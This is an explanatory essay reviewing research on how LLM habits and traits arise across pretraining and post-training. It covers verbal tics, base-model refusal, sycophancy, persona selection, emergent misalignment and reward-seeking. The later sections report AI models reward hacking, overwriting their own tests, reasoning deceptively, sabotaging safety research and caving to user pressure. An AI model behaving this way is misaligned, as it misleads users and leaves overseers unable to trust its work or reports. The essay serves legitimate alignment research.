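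A second explanation is that Anthropic trains Claude to be honest, and the model learns the vocabulary of honesty along with the behaviour. Zamaraeva and colleagues found a related effect in a dataset of 256,000 responses, whose developers had given each model a randomly chosen principle to follow. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Because the principles were assigned at random, the abstract instruction to be honest must have caused these changes in phrasing. But the effect came from prompting rather than training, the models were from 2023, and the researchers did not count the word "honest".

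The third explanation involves Claude's constitution, a long document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants the model to have. One forum user counted 46 uses of "genuine" and "genuinely" in it. If another model grades Claude's responses against this document, it may give higher scores to responses that sound like the document.

Several readers suspect the reverse, that Claude helped to write the constitution and put the words there itself. One remembers Claude Sonnet 4.5 having the habit before the constitution was public, though Anthropic may already have used a version of it in training. Others have noticed "genuinely" in Gemini and GPT-5, which the constitution can explain only if those models learned from Claude's writing.

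The last possibility is that the words themselves raise the grader's score. Calling an answer honest may make it sound more trustworthy without making it more accurate, and if a reward model scores such answers higher, training would reinforce the words directly. The experiment in which reward models gave higher scores for a "rather than" clause shows that wording can have this kind of effect, but no one has published the same test for "genuinely".

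The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The words are cues | Supply "Honestly," to a base model, and block such words in Claude | The base model becomes more accurate or candid, and Claude becomes less so |
| Training for honesty | Train for honesty on examples that avoid these words | The words still become more common |
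| Imitation of the constitution | Replace "genuinely" with "truly" throughout it and retrain | Claude overuses "truly" instead |
| Persuasion of the grader | Insert the words into finished answers without changing the facts | The grader gives higher scores |

Anyone with an open base model could run the first half of the test for cues. Most of the other tests require Anthropic's training data or graders. More than one explanation may be true. For example, the constitution could have supplied the word, a grader could have rewarded it for sounding sincere, and fine-tuning on Claude's own responses could have passed it on to the next model, as happened with the goblins.

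Claude has also offered an explanation. When a user asked which words in the constitution might have side effects, it picked "genuinely" and suggested that repeating the word would lead to a performance of authenticity. The criticism is plausible, but a model can produce plausible criticism of any text, so it isn't evidence about Claude's training.

### The odd vocabulary of o3

The claim that verbal habits come from pretraining is hardest to defend for some of the words in the reasoning of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. In excerpts that Apollo Research and OpenAI published that year, o3 uses words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" where their usual meanings make little sense. Such words became more frequent during reinforcement learning.

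These words are all ordinary English, so o3's base model must have given them some probability. But text written by people contains few examples of the strange uses, and raters who prefer familiar text would have discouraged them. It therefore seems likely that the words came from the base model and that most of the new usage developed in small steps during reinforcement learning. No one outside OpenAI can check this without access to o3's base model.

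Long reasoning traces make such a development more likely. Suppose that a word appears in an odd place once in a million tokens. A group of 16 answers of 200 tokens each has only a 0.3% chance of including such a use. If the traces are 10,000 tokens long, the chance is about 15%. Training can then reinforce the odd use along with the rest of a successful trace, and if the reward ignores the wording of the reasoning, nothing pushes the model back towards normal English.

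The words may have become useful to the model, perhaps as shorthand for a step that would otherwise take a sentence. They may also have spread by chance or alongside something useful. Researchers with access to the model could replace the odd words with plain ones partway through a trace and let it continue. If accuracy fell, the model was probably using them. Researchers could also repeat the reinforcement learning from the same base model. Different odd words in each run would point to chance, while the same words every time would suggest a cause that the runs share, such as the base model or the training tasks.

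## Do refusal, flattery and misbehaviour also start in the base model?

A trait such as caution or servility is harder to trace through training than a word. No keyword search can find it reliably, and two tests of the same trait can give different results for when it first appeared. But traits could arise by the same mechanism as verbal habits. Pretraining text contains cautious, servile and malicious characters, so a base model has to be able to write all of them, and later training could make one kind much more common.

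### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic give a general account of AI assistants. They extend the earlier proposal that models group truthful authors into a persona, applying it to character in general. In their account, a base model learns to simulate the people in novels, speeches and forum arguments, because predicting their words requires some model of their aims and temperaments. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas, and include fictional robots and earlier chatbots among them. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, whose side of the conversation the model writes.

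Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, even in unrelated conversations.

Suppose a model starts out assigning a 98% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 2% to it being a malicious one. A malicious programmer hides a security flaw in half of their answers, and a careful one leaves a flaw in 1%. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which makes the two characters about equally likely. A second flawed answer raises the probability of malice to 98%. But if the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps as teaching material, both characters would have written it equally often and the odds would not have changed.

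Real fine-tuning makes many small adjustments and need not follow Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not support a strict version of this view, in which fine-tuning only reweights existing characters.

#### Emergent misalignment

The example resembles a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, although the training responses were the same. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes the same pattern in Claude. Training it to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research, and asking for the cheating during training prevented this.

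Marks and colleagues also describe work on GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. One feature had the strongest effect on misbehaviour, which became more common when the researchers strengthened the feature and rarer when they weakened it. This feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This is the most direct evidence that emergent misalignment draws on characters learned from text, though nobody has removed such characters from the pretraining data to see whether the effect disappears.

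In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that directions in OLMo-3-7B's internal activity corresponding to other traits, such as evil and sycophancy, formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activity still changed its behaviour. However, a model can represent a trait without often displaying it.

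Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias this kind of evidence towards their view. They also cite studies that found features specific to post-trained models. In one study, these made up less than 1% of the total. Many concerned behaviour that chatbots are known for, including refusal.

### Refusal before safety training

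Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although many researchers used to assume that models learn to do so only in post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful requests and counted responses that opened with a common refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. Post-training therefore multiplied the odds of refusing a harmful request by about ten without making the models more likely to refuse harmless ones.

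Kissane and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal. Adding the chat model's direction to its base model made the base model refuse more often. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, as it does in chat models. So in these two models, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

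The Gemma 2 and Qwen base models may have learned to refuse from chatbots, since both date from after the release of ChatGPT, whose refusals had spread across the web. Readers also pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen's developers had added instruction data to the pretraining of the next Qwen generation and may have done the same for this one. The third model, LLaMA 1, is a better test because its training data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand, and removing the refusal direction did not stop it from refusing. Another early model, Pythia, refused only 13%.

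A base model could learn a crude form of refusal from human writing alone, because people often reply to requests for help by saying they can't give it. The polished refusals of newer base models probably come more from text written by other chatbots. *SafeEvo* (2026) found refusal rates between 15% and 48% in a more recent set of base models. The opening words of a response also affect how selectively a base model refuses.

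Editing the pretraining text can change this behaviour. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the text and trained new base models on it. Before any fine-tuning, the success rate of prompts designed to draw out harmful completions fell from 9.9% to 2.9% with one version of the method and to 1.0% with another.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with stated opinions, then asked a question on which people disagree. Large pretrained models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's views, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

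The blogger nostalgebraist found this hard to believe, since a base model has little reason to expect an unknown assistant to agree with everyone, and ran one of the tests on OpenAI's models in *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference, and a different ending to the prompt raised this only to 56.7%. On questions about language research, another base model, code-davinci-002, agreed 57% of the time, compared with 95% for its fine-tuned descendant text-davinci-002.

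One suggested explanation is that Anthropic's "pretrained" models were not pure base models. In related work, Anthropic first trained its models to behave as if they had just read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. If Perez and colleagues started from such a model, some of the agreement could have come from that training. The published descriptions don't make clear whether they did.

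#### Newer tests at every stage

Open models with a checkpoint for each stage allow the same comparison without this uncertainty. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three such models. The table shows how often each model agreed with the user's opinions in a version of Perez and colleagues' test.

| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final model |
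|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three base models favoured the user's view, much more than OpenAI's older base models had. Newer pretraining data may contain more conversations with agreeable chatbots, but the methods also differed. Yang and colleagues had another model judge written answers, and they discarded unclear ones.

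A test of social flattery, such as reassuring someone who had behaved badly, showed a larger change. Base models scored 41% to 53%, then 75% to 84% after fine-tuning on examples. Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

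That conclusion applies only to the preference training of these models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from leading chat models that had already been through preference training. If human raters preferred flattery, those chat models could have learned to flatter, and the models fine-tuned on their responses could have picked it up from them.

The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users rose by 11.7 points in its last stage, RL with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points in the same kind of stage. Yang and colleagues don't explain OLMo 3's increase. The small model in Soubki and colleagues' experiment had learned to follow wrong suggestions because suggestions in training were often right. Something similar might have happened in OLMo 3, but nobody has tested this.

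#### Deferring to a claim and caving to an objection

Some of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and in another, the user objected after the model had answered.

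For claims that came first, they separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far the claim moved it. Firmness is the lead of the model's answer a over the suggested answer b, ln(P(a)/P(b)), and the push is the amount by which the claim reduces that lead. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested wrong answer 20%, a lead of 1.10. A push of 1.5 puts the wrong answer ahead. With starting probabilities of 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.55, the same push leaves the right answer well ahead. Post-training made the starting lead much larger, so models could change fewer answers even when the push was just as large.

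Every base model already shifted towards claims in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared base models with their released versions on ten such rankings of influence across four datasets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. However, much of the shift came simply from mentioning an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

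When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. They abandoned at most 20% of correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of the firmest ones. Released models abandoned more than half of their least firm correct answers, and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Tülu 3 abandoned answers most often after fine-tuning on examples, and less often after preference training.

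Yao and colleagues say this can't be an amplification of something the base models do. That is fair for the firmest answers, where the base models almost never gave in, but too strong for loosely held answers, where they sometimes did.

Huang and Cai (2026) reached a different result in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the assistant had already given it, then had the user disagree. In most lines, models gave in before post-training began. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first pretraining stage, disagreement raised the chance of abandoning the verdict by 24 points compared with a neutral remark. After 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced instruction data, the increase was 59 points. In Apertus 8B, another open model, the effect stayed small until fine-tuning on examples.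 A base model may defend a verdict less firmly when it did not choose it, which could explain part of the conflict with Yao and colleagues.

Huang and Cai also examined which questions each model gave in on under pressure. In models with the usual sequence of post-training, the base model's pattern predicted little of the final model's, while the pattern after preference training predicted most of it. The exceptions were five OLMo-3 models trained by zero-RL. Their base model's pattern predicted between 33% and 94% of the variation that their answers without pressure did not explain. Reinforcement learning alone therefore preserved much more of the base model's pattern than the full sequence of post-training did.

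Preference training can still amplify flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that it does so when agreeing responses are over-represented among the base model's high-reward responses. The same condition lets an unrewarded phrase spread, and it explains why the effect on flattery can differ in size and direction between models.

### Teaching a model about badly behaved AI

Comparing checkpoints can show when a trait appears, but finding its cause requires changing the training text. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several models on invented documents (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). One set described a Claude that often games its reward, known as reward hacking, for example by exaggerating to please a grader, while the other described a Claude that never does. The documents discussed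 reward hacking without demonstrating it.

The researchers then gave the models tasks that slightly encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% with the second. Reasoning about how to get a high reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% with the first set. It also rose, to 2.2%, with the second, perhaps because some of those documents presented honest work as the best way to earn reward. One of the smaller models did not hack more after reading about hacking, and the researchers don't know why.

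More serious misbehaviour stayed very rare. After simple training on answer formats, a small Claude model that had learned from the first set of documents tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09% of attempts, compared with 0.02% for the model that had not seen the documents.

Realistic post-training removed most of these effects. The rate of overwriting tests fell to zero or nearly zero, and deception returned to normal in all but one case, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Small increases in milder reward hacking remained. The effects tended to survive reinforcement learning better than fine-tuning on examples. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, which already reflect the documents, while fine-tuning uses responses from another source.

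A model can also retain a trait that it no longer shows. In an additional experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models until they showed very little reasoning about reward, then used reinforcement learning to train them on a toy task that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat, but those previously trained on text about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about reward much more often.

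#### Changing what pretraining says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment at Geodesic, described in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training, and changed only the text about AI. One version used ordinary data, and another used data with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the last two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

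They tested each base model with two sets of questions. Each question offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
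| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect carried over to the second set. Ordinary data already contains many descriptions of badly behaved AI, from science fiction to research on deception, so adding more may have made little difference. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. The documents about well-behaved AI often explained why the system had rejected the other option, and a model trained on filtered text would have had little chance to learn those reasons.

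All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on examples and preference training. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, and the one trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary data, perhaps because a behaviour is easier to train away when the model represents it clearly.

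The good examples also worked when the model read them late. Without the special prompt, the model that had read them throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training. The figure was 15.2% for a model that read them only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, half from the invented documents. As with "wait" and "Okay", a small amount of text at the end of the base model's training can have a large effect.

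Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and the models were too small for more realistic tests. Tice and colleagues ran each version only once. They also did not apply RL with verifiable rewards, so they can't say whether the good character would survive it. The good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment either. This is a problem for the simplest reading of the persona model, under which a strong initial expectation that the Assistant is good should take more evidence to overturn.

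### Does heavier reinforcement learning create new motives?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how far their account extends. Programs that learned Go or chess by reinforcement learning alone became good at pursuing a goal without training on text about people with goals. Heavier reinforcement learning could also teach a language model to pursue a goal, which might not belong to any persona. They expect models to reuse existing characters where possible, because that is easier than building a new source of goals. They also say that their account did not seem to become less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they did not measure this.

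One of their own tests complicates this account, because it found that post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user was about to flip a coin to choose between a pleasant task and a harmful one, and let the model continue the user's text. In one example, it wrote the outcome that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model showed no such preference on average. Either the Assistant's preferences had influenced other text, or the network had acquired preferences of its own.

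#### Siding with the grader

The best evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens a motive comes from o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused OpenAI training run with no safety training. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. In one test, a late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones.

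To measure this, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. The first copy learned that the grader rewards one style of code, such as list comprehensions, while the developer prefers another, such as for-loops. The second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference between how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy writes list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model with only a general tendency to write list comprehensions would have a gap of zero, because both copies would use them equally often.

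The gap grew from early to late checkpoints when the grader's wishes conflicted with those of the user or the developer, but it stayed small when the conflict was between two other authorities. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early one's on whether the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost. As a check, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

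This shows that the model's motive changed during reinforcement learning, at least in the sense of what its behaviour depends on. But Højmark and colleagues started from early RL checkpoints and did not report the gap in o3's base model, so RL could have amplified a motive that was already there. The base model could have learned it from human text, much of which is by people writing for examiners, editors and bosses, some of whom care more about getting a good mark than about the work itself.

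A defender of the persona model can therefore say that training selected the character of an ambitious student. That may be right, but if any motive a person has ever had counts as a persona, almost no result could count against the persona model. To be testable, it needs to predict which other traits come with the motive. For instance, an ambitious student should also worry about marks when nobody is grading.

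#### Split personas

An experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 provides some evidence against that kind of prediction. Anthropic trained an early version of the model on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model then pursued reward even when this required harmful or deceptive actions. But it seemed well behaved in situations without an obvious grader, or where seeking reward and behaving well led to the same action. It showed no sign of the general malice that had followed training on insecure code.

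One explanation, the "split personas" argument, is that reinforcement learning on a task that rewards cheating teaches a model both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in tasks like this one. Other training cancels the general lesson but leaves much of the specific one. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time in every situation, and training on flawed coding tasks raises the log-odds of cheating by 4 everywhere and by another 4 in coding tasks. If training on ordinary conversation then removes the general increase, the model goes back to cheating 1% of the time in conversation but cheats about 36% of the time in coding tasks.

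Beliefs could split in the same way. In a hacking incident that Anthropic reported, a Claude model with access to the real internet concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that certified its connections. When outside systems began installing software it had published, it assumed they were part of the simulation. If a model has earned reward only in simulated networks, training has never rewarded it for concluding that a network is real.

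If this argument is right, more training in good character wouldn't solve the problem while some training tasks still rewarded bad behaviour. It might just teach the model to produce better excuses for it. But the argument is an interpretation of existing results, and its proponents have not yet tested it with their own experiment.

It also leaves open where the separate personas come from. In a moderate version, each is still a character from pretraining, and the context determines which one appears. Marks and colleagues allow for something like this, describing a simple mechanism, learned in post-training, that switches between characters according to what earns reward. The system as a whole then pursues a goal that none of the characters has. A stronger version holds that reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that earns reward, whether or not a human character would do it. Its supporters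 cite reasoning traces, such as o3's, that become less readable under heavy training. But odd wording is only weak evidence that the motive behind it is strange, and Marks and colleagues note that a model may not treat its reasoning as something the Assistant says.

Experiments could separate some of these possibilities. One proposal is to use reinforcement learning to teach a model an arbitrary rule, such as using very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe. If the model's reasoning then attributes the rule to a grader, that would suggest a single motive of pleasing graders, applied to each new situation. If the model follows the rule without mentioning a grader, a collection of separate habits is more likely. Researchers could also test whether reward-seeking began before reinforcement learning by measuring the grader gap in a base model, then training copies of it with and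 without documents about reward-seeking AI. The toy experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that the documents would make a difference, but all of their models learned to cheat once cheating was rewarded.
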